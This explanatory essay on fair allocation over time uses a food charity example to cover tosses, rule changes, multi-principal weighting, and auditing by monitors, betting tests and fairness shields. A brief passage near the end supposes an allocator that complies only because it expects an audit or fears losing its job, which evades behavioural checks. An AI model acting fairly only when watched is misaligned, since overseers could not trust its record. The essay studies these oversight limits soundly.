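| 3 | 4–3 | A | B | B |
| 4 | 9–4 | A | A | A |
| 5 | 5–4 | B | B | B |
| 6 | 3–2 | B | B | A |
| 7 | 8–5 | A | A | B |
| 8 | 4–1 | B | A | A |
| 9 | 2–6 | B | B | B |
| 10 | 3–9 | B | B | B |

The next table adds two of the simple rules for comparison. A household counts as urgent when it is short by 8 kg or more.

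| Rule | Final totals (A–B) | Largest running gap | Shortfall covered | Urgent cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate, A first | 5–5 | 1 | 42 kg | 1 |
| Minimum first | 4–6 | 2 | 50 kg | 0 |
| Capped gap | 5–5 | 2 | 54 kg | 1 |
| Weighted score | 5–5 | 2 | 56 kg | 0 |
| Follow need | 8–2 | 8 | 59 kg | 0 |

All three combinations cover much more of the shortfall than alternation does, and their running gap never exceeds 2. The weighted score does best here, but only because a weight of 2 suits this sequence. With a weight of 6, A would go without on day 4, when it is 9 kg short. The unit also matters, because if the charity kept the weight at 2 but measured shortfalls in pounds, the final totals would be 6–4.

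The cap fails on day 7, when A is 8 kg short but already two parcels ahead. The charity could exempt urgent cases from the cap and let B catch up afterwards. In this sequence, that covers the same 54 kg, still ends at 5–5 and misses no urgent case, though the gap briefly reaches 3.

The rules' results differ more when one household's need is always greater. If A is 9 kg short every day and B is 4 kg short, minimum first gives A every parcel. The other two rules give A a lead of two or three parcels and then alternate, so over 100 days the totals are nearly equal, although A's need is always more than twice B's. A charity that wants neither result could limit the gap as a share of all parcels, for example by guaranteeing each household 40% of them.

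### When a compromise undoes the goal

A weighted score can also fail when one part concerns what people receive and the other concerns how they end up. Simonetto and Notarnicola (2022), in *Achievement and Fragility of Long-term Equitability*, simulated an aid organisation that divides a health budget among nine countries in sub-Saharan Africa every year for ten years. It tries to minimise

ρ × (squared differences in funding) + (squared differences in life expectancy),

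comparing funding between all pairs of countries and each country's life expectancy with its neighbours' average. The weight ρ sets how much equal funding matters.

When ρ was zero, life expectancy rose faster in countries that started behind, such as Uganda, and more slowly in countries doing well, such as Kenya. But even a small positive ρ made neighbours' life expectancies more unequal than at the start. Average life expectancy hardly changed, so the more equal funding brought no clear overall gain.

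The two aims conflict because countries turn money into health at different rates. Equal shares can produce unequal results, as with the tutor's two pupils. If health rises in proportion to funding, doubling an equally divided budget also doubles the gap in health between countries.

In a second simulation, 25 invented communities modelled on Malawi received money for health and education. Simonetto and Notarnicola varied the weight on equal funding from 0 to 1, giving the remaining weight to equal outcomes. Even a weight of 0.2 on equal funding left outcomes more unequal after ten years than at the start. Some compromises left both funding and outcomes more unequal than before, including one that also considered the communities' preferences.

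These results are a good reason to test a weighted score before using it, but they don't show that compromise is generally a mistake. A weight of 0.2 can still have a large effect, because one part of the score is measured in money and the other in years. In the nine-country case, the funding part also adds up 72 differences and the outcome part only nine. A compromise that leaves both measures worse than at the start may still be the best available, because when an allocator minimises a weighted sum of two inequalities, no other division it could have chosen would have made both smaller. The simulations also assume that health spending causes the gains in life expectancy that accompany it.

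An organisation that mainly wants equal outcomes could make that its goal and set a minimum level of funding for everyone, instead of averaging the two aims. It would also need to keep measuring outcomes. When Simonetto and Notarnicola gave the organisation a wrong estimate of how funding affects health, policies that adjusted to each year's results did better than one that fixed the allocation in advance.

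### Why not toss the coin again?

Once the charity has chosen a rule, it has to keep to it, which is hard to justify if the rule is based on equal chances. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond compared giving an indivisible good outright to one of two people with tossing a coin to decide who gets it. Many people prefer the toss, although either way one person ends up with the good and the other with nothing.

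Mark Machina illustrated the difficulty in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than choose between them. Abby wins the toss, but Ben points out that his mother still has one treat and two children, so by her own preference she should toss again. She answers, "sorry kid, you had your chance," in the version retold in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020).

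Her answer is right, but an allocator that considers only future outcomes can't give it. It always prefers tossing to choosing, so it never hands over the treat. If it tosses once more only when Abby wins the first toss, her chance falls to a quarter and Ben's rises to three-quarters. To keep the chances equal, the allocator has to take into account the chance Ben already had.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2025), in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend counting past chances with a harder case. An allocator can give a good to R without any loss, or toss a coin between B and G with a small loss to the winner. It prefers the toss because that spreads the chances. But after the toss, giving the good to R would avoid the loss. An allocator that foresees this change of mind might conclude that tossing is pointless. They reply that a chance is a benefit in itself, and that ignoring the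 result would destroy this benefit. A simpler argument for following the result is that an allocator that would ignore it never gave B or G a real chance.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a possible requirement on an agent's goals, that its choices after some history should not depend on pasts that did not happen. A fair coin toss breaks this requirement, because giving the parcel to A on heads is fair only if the allocator would have given it to B on tails. The charity's fairness memory therefore has to include the terms of each draw as well as the winner.

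People often revise how they allocated chances after learning part of the result. Andreoni and colleagues asked students to allocate ten of 20 lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families, one of which would win $10. A computer had already allocated the other ten, usually unequally, and most students used their own tickets to balance the totals. The researchers then told them that one of their own tickets had won, without saying which, and unexpectedly let them reallocate. In the main version, students revised 68% of their choices, mostly to an even split of their own ten tickets.

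Each decision looks fair alone, but together they favour one family. If A holds all ten of the computer's tickets and B gets all ten of the student's, each has a 50% chance. If the student will instead split the student's tickets evenly between A and B whenever one of those tickets wins, A's chance is 50% plus half of the other 50%, or 75%.

In a later version, students could give up the chance to revise. They strictly preferred to give it up in 41% of cases and to keep it in 30%. Those most likely to switch were also more likely than others to keep the option, which suggests that many saw no inconsistency. A charity's staff might likewise want to change the result after a draw, so the commitment should state in advance that the first valid result stands.

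### When nobody knows the last day

An agent can keep a promise to even things out later only if the allocations continue for long enough. Under the six-day blocks, if the charity has a 5% chance of closing after each day, B has only a 74% chance of receiving any parcels and a 57% chance of receiving all six. If the charity closes after day 6, A will have received six parcels and B none.

Someone who controls the closing date can also use it to favour a household. With a daily coin toss, A will be ahead at some point if the charity continues long enough, so a manager who favours A can wait until then to close. The manager can gain A at most one parcel this way if the households alternate.

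Not knowing the end date also makes it harder to use supplies well. Suppose a charity has 120 kg of rice and will close sometime between day 10 and day 20. If it gives out 12 kg a day, it may run out halfway, and if it gives out 6 kg a day, it may close with half the rice unused. *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty* (2022) proves that when an allocator knows only the earliest and latest possible end dates, no method can guarantee results arbitrarily close to those achievable with a known end date. This holds even if the same request arrives at every step and the allocator knows the request in advance.

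Unpredictable demand similarly limits what an agent can promise. *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units* (2026) compares what each group can expect to receive with its expected demand and its priority. When demand can change arbitrarily over time, the best possible guarantee is 1/(1 + R), where R is the priority-weighted load on the system, so the guarantee is 1/2 when R is 1 and 1/3 when R is 2. Better guarantees are possible when demand follows a stable pattern.

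A charity with an uncertain future should therefore cap the running gap at a level it could defend if it closed tomorrow. It could also hold back enough supplies to make up the shortfall for whoever is behind. With a cap of 2, a reserve of two parcels is enough for two households, though any food in it must not spoil.

### Choosing the rule after the result

An allocator that can choose its rule afterwards can justify nearly any result. For the ten-day sequence above, the charity could defend all of these splits:

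| Split (A–B) | Possible defence |
|---|---|
| 10–0 | A won a single fair toss for all ten parcels |
| 8–2 | Each parcel went to the household with the larger shortfall that day |
| 6–4 | Parcels were roughly in proportion to total shortfalls, which were 49 and 39 kg |
| 5–5 | Totals were equal over the ten days |
| 4–6 | Urgent cases came first, then whoever had fewer parcels |
| 3–7 | Totals were equal since last month, when A got four more |
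| 0–10 | B won a single fair toss for all ten parcels |

The tosses and last month's record would have to be real, but a charity with enough records and rules to choose from will usually find some that suit it.

A policy is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that, if the allocator may also choose between policies by lottery, every Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of people's expected benefits for some choice of weights. Any allocator with such a policy can therefore find weights that make it look like the best one. For example, an allocator whose policy gave everything to A can justify it by putting all the weight on A.

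*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two forms of this practice in machine learning. In one, an analyst keeps the same measure of fairness but adds or removes characteristics, such as race or age, until the result looks fair. In the other, the analyst searches for a measure that the system passes. Remedies for the first can draw on statisticians' remedies for selective reporting, but remedies for the second are still at an early stage.

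*Self-interest and fairness* (Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido, 2025) reports an experiment in which one of two participants divided money that depended on the work of both, who were rewarded differently for their effort. Those dividing the money tended to follow whichever principle of justice gave them the most. An allocator with no stake of its own could similarly choose whichever principle gives the most to a recipient it favours.

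### When may the rule change?

The charity should be able to change its rule, since it may discover that its measure of need is wrong or that its food makes people ill. But switching between two fair rules can be unfair. Suppose that in the original 12-day example, the charity allocates by need through day 8, just before B becomes the needier household, and then switches to a daily coin toss. A can expect 10 parcels and B 2, which is more unequal than either rule would produce if kept throughout.

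Advance notice makes this kind of switch harder. The charity should announce a new rule before anyone can tell whom it will favour, and start it on a date fixed in advance, such as the beginning of the next period. If the charity already knows that some events would justify a different rule, it can write those events into the original commitment. A promise to alternate unless a household is 8 kg short is a single rule with two parts, so the charity is not changing the rule when it uses the second part.

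The charity also has to settle what it owes under the old rule. If it abandons the six-day blocks after day 6 and starts tossing a coin, A can expect nine parcels in total and B three. B accepted six days without food in return for the next six parcels, so the charity should deliver those parcels first or carry them over as a debt. Under a rule of daily coin tosses, the charity owes an unlucky household nothing, because it never promised equal totals.

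Finally, someone other than the allocator should approve the change. An agent that can rewrite its own commitment whenever it finds a good reason is hardly bound by it, and judging by the table of possible defences, it will usually find one. A board that includes people from both households could decide, while the allocator only proposes changes and gives evidence. In an emergency, the allocator might have to stop a harmful delivery at once, but it need not also choose the permanent replacement.

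### Serving people who disagree about the facts

Changing priorities over time can be part of the original agreement in one setting, where an agent acts for several principals (the people or organisations that jointly control it) who want different things and hold different beliefs. Andrew Critch described this setting in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) and developed it with Stuart Russell in *Servant of Many Masters*.

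In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour itself. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this rule, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

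A robot that always weights their benefits equally can't carry out this bet. Whatever the colour, giving one of them everything scores ½ × 30 = 15 and splitting scores 20, so it always splits. Critch and Russell prove that no other fixed weights would give both of them 27.

The proof that weights must shift has three steps:

1. Any Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁ × (Alice's expected benefit) + w₂ × (Bob's expected benefit), judged before the robot sees anything. Each expectation uses that person's own beliefs.
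2. If the weights add up to 1, they can serve as probabilities. Imagine a hidden coin that makes Alice's beliefs true and her benefit the only one that counts with probability w₁, and does the same for Bob with probability w₂. The best policy for this imaginary problem maximises the same sum.
3. In the imaginary problem, the robot learns about the coin from what it observes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each side becomes proportional to wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations), where Pᵢ is the probability that person i gave to what the robot has seen.

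If the weights start equal, a red cake changes them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, while splitting it scores 20. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the weights would stay fixed, as in an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

Small disagreements can add up over a long sequence. Suppose two councils jointly fund the charity and start with equal weights, and one expects 60% of nights to be cold while the other expects 40%. If seven of the first ten nights are cold, the first council's weight rises to (0.6/0.4)⁴ ≈ 5 times the second's, or about 84% against 16%. Households in the second council's area could then get less food because their council misjudged the weather.

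That result conflicts with both equal weights and cumulative equity, and Alice and Bob's agreement is a weaker reason to accept it than it seems. If the true chance of a red cake is p, the bet gives Alice 30p on average and Bob 30(1 − p). The total is 30, compared with 40 from splitting, so no value of p makes both better off than half a cake would. They agree to the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the chance of a red cake. Companies that understand the risk might still be free to accept such a bet, but a charity shouldn't make one with the food of households that never agreed to it.

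*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the idea in a simulated grid representing a frozen lake. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping in the wrong direction. When the first principal's belief was correct, the agent headed for goal 2 at first, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row, a run to which the second principal had given a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

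The agent's first move failed on slippery ice. The first principal had considered that impossible, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover. Anyone entering such an agreement should therefore avoid treating unlikely events as impossible.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much future reward the losing principal expected at each step. The second principal still expected to do well until the agent turned away from goal 2, while the first expected nothing after one move. They point out that losing principals may be tempted to end the cooperation. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) extends the problem to objectives that discount the future differently. Consistent choices again depend on both the agent's history and its present situation.

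The principals could agree in advance that nobody's weight will fall below a set minimum. They would expect somewhat less benefit under their initial beliefs, but a principal whose weight fell would have more reason to keep the agreement.

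## How can anyone check that the commitment was kept?

Suppose household B suspects that the charity's daily coin toss favours household A. B might want to know whether past tosses were fair, whether future ones will be, or whether fairness is one of the allocator's own aims. Each question needs different evidence. A complete record can show that past decisions complied, but the charity may change the coin tomorrow. An allocator could also comply for years only because somebody is watching.

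### What each rule leaves to inspect

Cumulative equity is the easiest rule to check, because anyone with a complete log can count the parcels. Equal chances are much harder, because the result of a toss doesn't reveal what the chances were. To tell a 50% chance from a 55% chance, an auditor needs about 780 draws:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the bias. At one parcel a day, the audit would take more than two years. Over 12 days, the auditor could call the coin unfair only if one household got at least ten parcels. That happens about 5% of the time with a 55% coin and about 4% of the time with a fair one, so the test would be almost useless.

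For a need-based rule, an auditor can use the log to check that the charity served the household with the larger recorded shortfall, but not that the recorded shortfalls were right. Recipients may overstate their needs, and staff may adjust the figures to fit a choice they have already made. The auditor therefore also needs independent evidence, such as visits to a random sample of households, and proof that staff recorded each shortfall before deciding.

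### Gaps in the log

A log can also be misleading if it omits requests. Suppose a charity grants 40 of 80 requests (50%) from the north of a town and 40 of 100 (40%) from the south. If staff leave 20 refused southern requests out of the log, both rates appear to be 50%. Similarly, a 6–6 split between A and B looks perfect if nobody recorded that a third household asked for food every day and got none.

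The charity can make such omissions harder by giving every applicant a numbered receipt and publishing the numbers in the log. Anyone whose number is missing can then prove it. Stock records also help, but they can reveal only deliveries left out of the log, not refusals.

If the log does reveal a breach, the auditor should report its size in a form that recipients can use. The 8–4 split from the 12-day example has a Gini coefficient of 0.17, which tells household B little about what it might be owed. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, propose a measure in the same units as the resource, called the minimum reallocation of excess. It treats totals within a set tolerance of the average as equal. If recipient i has xᵢ, the average is m and the tolerance is τ, the recipient's excess is

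eᵢ = max(0, |xᵢ − m| − τm),

and the measure is half the sum of the differences between each eᵢ and the average excess.

The idea is useful, but the formula is seriously flawed because it ignores whether a recipient is above or below the average. If A has 10 parcels and B has none, both are 5 away from the average and the measure is zero.

A simpler measure is the smallest number of parcels that would have to move to bring everyone within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 20%, a 10–0 split needs four parcels to move and an 8–4 split needs one.

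### Showing that a lottery was honest

An auditor doesn't need hundreds of draws if the charity can prove how it made each one. The main tool for this is a cryptographic commitment. A program turns a file into a short code, called a fingerprint, which the charity publishes. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the file's contents if they include a long secret number, and the charity can't later produce a different file with the same fingerprint.

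Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a use of this idea proposed by the computer scientist Ed Felten. Airport security staff would commit to a secret random value each morning, and at the end of the day the public could check that they had chosen people to search at random. A charity could do something similar:

1. Write the allocation rule and a long secret random number in a file, and publish the file's fingerprint.
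2. Generate a second random number in public, for example by rolling dice in front of the households.
3. Use both numbers and the date to compute each day's winner.
4. Publish the file at the end of the period, so that anyone can check the fingerprint and recompute every winner.

Without the dice, the charity could try different secret numbers before publishing anything. About one in 4,096 would give A all 12 parcels, and the draw would still pass every check. Because the charity must commit to a number before anyone rolls the dice, it can't know which secret number would help A.

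Publishing everything is not always acceptable, since the rule may use private information. Felten's blog post *Accountable Algorithms* describes a checkpoint that always searches people on a secret list and searches everyone else with a 5% probability. Further cryptography would let a traveller check that they were selected correctly without learning whether they were on the list or chosen at random.

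The talk abstract *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* (Max Planck Institute for Informatics) describes how to build entire logs this way. The method combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The public can confirm that every decision followed the same policy. For example, a charity could prove that it always served the household with the larger recorded shortfall, without publishing anyone's shortfall. But the proof would be valid even if the recorded shortfalls were false.

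### Estimating the chances as decisions arrive

If the charity made no such commitment, an auditor has to estimate the chances from the results. A runtime monitor is a program that updates this estimate after every decision. As Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Fairness*, a monitor can track A's share of past parcels exactly, with no assumptions about how the charity chose, but its estimate of A's underlying chance needs a margin of error.

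The margin depends on how the auditor uses the monitor. These figures apply their formulas to a chance that never changes, with 95% confidence.

| Draws so far | Margin at one moment chosen in advance | Margin that holds at every moment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±14 points | ±28 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.1 points |

An auditor who checks once, after a fixed number of draws, can use the narrower margin, but one who checks continuously and may raise the alarm at any time needs the wider one. With the narrower margin, a continuous auditor would almost certainly raise a false alarm at some point in an endless run.

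*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) reports that its monitors took less than a millisecond to update after each observation, so speed is not a problem. A monitor's assumptions matter more. Suppose an allocator favours A 90% of the time for a long stretch and then favours B 90% of the time for an equally long one. A and B have equal chances overall, but a monitor that assumes the chances are constant would confidently report a bias towards A during the first stretch.

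*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023) handles systems with hidden states of this kind, but the auditor must already know an upper limit on the system's mixing time, the time it takes to settle into its long-run pattern. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) instead estimates the current fairness of systems that change as they make decisions. In the version that Cano and colleagues summarise, the monitor must know how much each outcome changes the chances, but not the initial chances.

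Without any assumptions, no monitor can determine how an allocator will treat A and B in the long run. An allocator might give B every parcel for some number of days and then give A every parcel forever. Until the switch, its record is identical to that of an allocator that will always give B every parcel.

### Betting against the allocator

Auditors often want to test for bias repeatedly and stop as soon as they find it, but ordinary statistical tests produce too many false alarms when used this way. If an auditor runs a separate test on each of 20 batches of fair decisions, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

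*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem with an imaginary sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. For the charity's coin, the sceptic starts with 1 unit of money and, before each toss, stakes a fraction λ of their current money on A. Their money is multiplied by 1 + λ if A wins and by 1 − λ if B wins, so a negative λ is a bet on B.

If the coin is fair, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the sceptic's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the total after every toss and report a bias once it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. At λ = ½, the largest stake the method allows, eight wins in a row for A turn 1 unit into about 26.

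The advantage is greatest when the bias is large. If A's true chance is 75%, a sceptic who always stakes the best amount needs about 25 tosses on average, whereas an auditor who planned for 780 has to wait for all 780. At 55%, the sceptic needs about 600. In practice the sceptic has to learn the best stake from earlier results, which takes more tosses.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. At a given false alarm rate, betting almost always detected unfair models sooner. Uncorrected repeated tests were faster in a few cases, but only with false alarm rates of around 50% or more.

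A commitment that tolerates small differences between groups is much harder to test, because the expected length of an audit grows roughly in proportion to 1/(gap − tolerance)². If the true gap between two groups is 5 percentage points and the commitment allows 4, an audit takes about 25 times as long as it would if the commitment allowed no gap.

The method can also detect a bias that begins partway through, but it guarantees this only if the bias continues. A charity that favours A for a month and then stops may escape detection. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of fairness, especially after only a few decisions.

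### Changing decisions before they break the rule

Monitors and tests can find a breach only after it has begun. A fairness shield is a separate program that watches an allocator's decisions and changes the few that would break a fairness rule. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, show how to make the cheapest changes that guarantee compliance by a deadline. Their algorithm works backwards. At the deadline, the remaining cost is zero if the allocations meet the rule and infinite if they don't. At each earlier step, the expected remaining cost is

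v = sum over possible recommendations of probability × min(v if kept, c + v if changed),

where c is the cost of changing that recommendation.

Suppose the charity has four parcels to give over four days, and the households' final totals may differ by at most 2. Household A has received the first two. The allocator recommends A 70% of the time, and changing a recommendation carries a penalty of either 1 or 5, with equal probability, depending on how much more A needs the parcel that day.

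If A also gets the third parcel, B must get the fourth. The expected cost of ensuring that is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. If B gets the third parcel, either household can get the fourth, so the expected cost is 0. When the allocator recommends A on day 3, the shield therefore gives the parcel to B if the change costs 1. If the change costs 5, the shield gives the parcel to A and changes the fourth recommendation if necessary.

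The shield tracks running counts rather than the full sequence of decisions, so the calculation is fast. It took about a second for limits on the difference between two groups' acceptance rates over 100 decisions. The shield also needs a forecast of the allocator's future recommendations. If the forecast is wrong, the shield's changes are more disruptive than necessary, but the rule still holds at the deadline in every run.

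Cano and colleagues tested shields on models trained with four standard data sets, including credit and criminal justice records. Without a shield, the models exceeded the permitted gap in 44% of cases for equal selection rates and 65% for equal opportunity. With a shield, they never exceeded it at the deadline.

With a permitted gap of 10 percentage points, the average loss of accuracy was below 9% in every test of equal selection rates, and often below 2%. For equal opportunity, it ranged from about 2% to about 60%. One likely reason for the larger losses is that equal opportunity compares only people who turn out to be qualified, and the shield has to act before that information is available.

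For commitments with repeated deadlines, they tested three variants over ten periods of 50 decisions each.

| Variant | Method | Runs within the limit, equal selection rates | Runs within the limit, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Fair | Reuses one shield and starts afresh each period | 96% | 100% |
| Static-BW | Keeps both groups' rates within the same fixed range each period | 83% | 56% |
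| Dynamic | Recalculates the shield each period from the whole record | 100% | 100% |

Static-Fair can fail because equal rates in every period may still produce unequal rates overall, as in the two-year lending example. Static-BW avoids that problem because if both groups' rates are between 40% and 50% in every period, their overall rates are too. But it intervenes only if enough members of each group apply in a period, which often did not happen in the tests.

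Corrections near a deadline can be hard on individuals. In the last week, a shield may refuse an applicant because of how the allocator treated other members of their group months earlier. The commitment is to groups, and the shield doesn't protect an individual's claim to be judged on their own case.

### Gentler corrections

These shields override the allocator only once a breach becomes likely. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) propose a shield that intervenes with a probability that rises as the record becomes more unequal. It is meant to keep the running average within a tolerated range and bring it to a stricter target in the long run.

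Suppose the allocator recommends A 65% of the time, and the charity wants A's long-run share to be 50%. The charity must set the shield to overturn 23% of recommendations for A when A's share is 50%, because 0.65 × 0.77 ≈ 0.50. The shield then changes 15% of all decisions in the long run, and no method could reach the target with fewer changes.

The short-term guarantee is weaker. Suppose the tolerated range is 40–60%, the long-run target is 50% and the allocator's own rate is already within the range. The chance of being outside the range after t decisions is provably at most 2e^(−t/3200), but this bound drops below 5% only after about 11,800 decisions. The true chance is usually much lower, so Cano and colleagues calculate it exactly for the early part of the run and use the bound only for the rest.

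They also cover allocators whose behaviour changes unpredictably. In that case the shield can guarantee a range, but not an exact target. If it overturns 40% of recommendations for A when A's share is 60%, and more when the share is higher, A's long-run share can't exceed 60%, even if the allocator always recommends A.

In tests with a permitted gap of 15 percentage points between two groups, energy shields left an average gap of 2.6 points after 500 decisions and made about 25 changes. Dynamic shields left a gap of 7.2 points but made about six changes, because they let the gap stay near the limit. An organisation that cares only about staying within the limit would probably prefer dynamic shields.

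Energy shields keep shares within a range but don't limit the running gap. If the range is 40–60%, A can be 200 parcels ahead after 1,000. A charity that has promised a small running gap needs a limit on the gap, counted in parcels.

### Testing a policy's effects before using it

Some commitments concern how recipients fare later, for example that a new lending policy won't leave a group's members with lower savings after two years. An auditor can observe a breach only after the harm has happened. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm called ELF that tests such a requirement before anyone uses the policy. ELF needs records of an earlier policy's decisions and what happened to people afterwards, but not a formula for delayed impact.

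ELF uses one part of the records to train a new policy and the rest to test it. To estimate the new policy's effects from the old policy's results, it gives more weight to decisions that the new policy would make more often. For example, if the old policy approved a certain kind of applicant 50% of the time and the new one would approve them 75% of the time, results from approvals count 1.5 times and results from refusals count half. ELF then calculates a cautious estimate of the new policy's effect. If the estimate doesn't meet the requirement, ELF returns "No Solution Found" instead of the policy.

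The probability that ELF returns a policy that breaks the requirement is at most δ, which the user chooses. This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The world has not changed since the organisation collected the records.
- The old policy sometimes made every kind of decision that the new one might make.
- A given decision has the same effect on a given kind of person under either policy.
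- The data meet the conditions of the statistical test that ELF uses.

The first assumption is hard to meet for the very effects that ELF is meant to control. Measuring a ten-year effect requires records that are at least ten years old, and Weber and colleagues acknowledge that such records may no longer describe how people respond. The third assumption could fail if a new policy approves so many more people that they start to affect one another, for example by competing for the same jobs.

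The ELF experiments used data on young people leaving foster care in the United States, but a formula generated the later effects. With δ set at 10%, ELF never returned an unfair policy in the main test of 500 trials. Methods that enforced ordinary fairness rules, such as equal selection rates, always broke at least one of the two requirements. With about 1,000 records, ELF's policies were 83% accurate, compared with over 90% for the other methods. With about 4,000 records, it returned a policy in 91% of trials. These results support the mathematics but provide no evidence about real effects on young people.

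### Does the allocator hold the commitment as its own aim?

A shield can make the results fair while the allocator behind it remains as biased as before, so fair results are poor evidence that the allocator is unbiased. An auditor can learn more from the allocator's recommendations from before the shield changed any. If the shield has to intervene often, the allocator would probably break the commitment without it.

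Good behaviour without a shield is not conclusive either. An allocator that complies only because it expects an audit leaves the same log as one that would comply anyway. Surprise audits can distinguish the two, but only if the allocator can't detect them.

*Towards Responsible AI* proposes a way to assess an agent's intentions after the fact. The method measures the agent's agency, or how much influence it had over an outcome, and its "intention quotient", which reflects how far its choices favoured that outcome. It also examines how the agent would have acted in similar situations. This could help the charity distinguish an allocator that steered parcels to A from one that had little control over where they went.

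But an intention inferred from behaviour may not be the agent's final aim. An allocator might work hard to keep totals equal only because it would otherwise lose its job, and none of the methods above can rule that out. The households may have no reason to care while the checks are working, but they would have more reason if the charity planned to remove the shield or let the allocator handle a new resource that nobody was monitoring.

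### Logging duties in law

All these checks depend on records that the allocator might prefer not to keep, so the law can help by requiring them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise.

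These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope.

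Six months of logs would be enough to check a 12-day commitment, but not to check equal totals over a year or detect a 55% bias in a daily coin toss. An organisation that makes a longer commitment should therefore promise to keep its log until the period has ended and recipients have had time to challenge the result.
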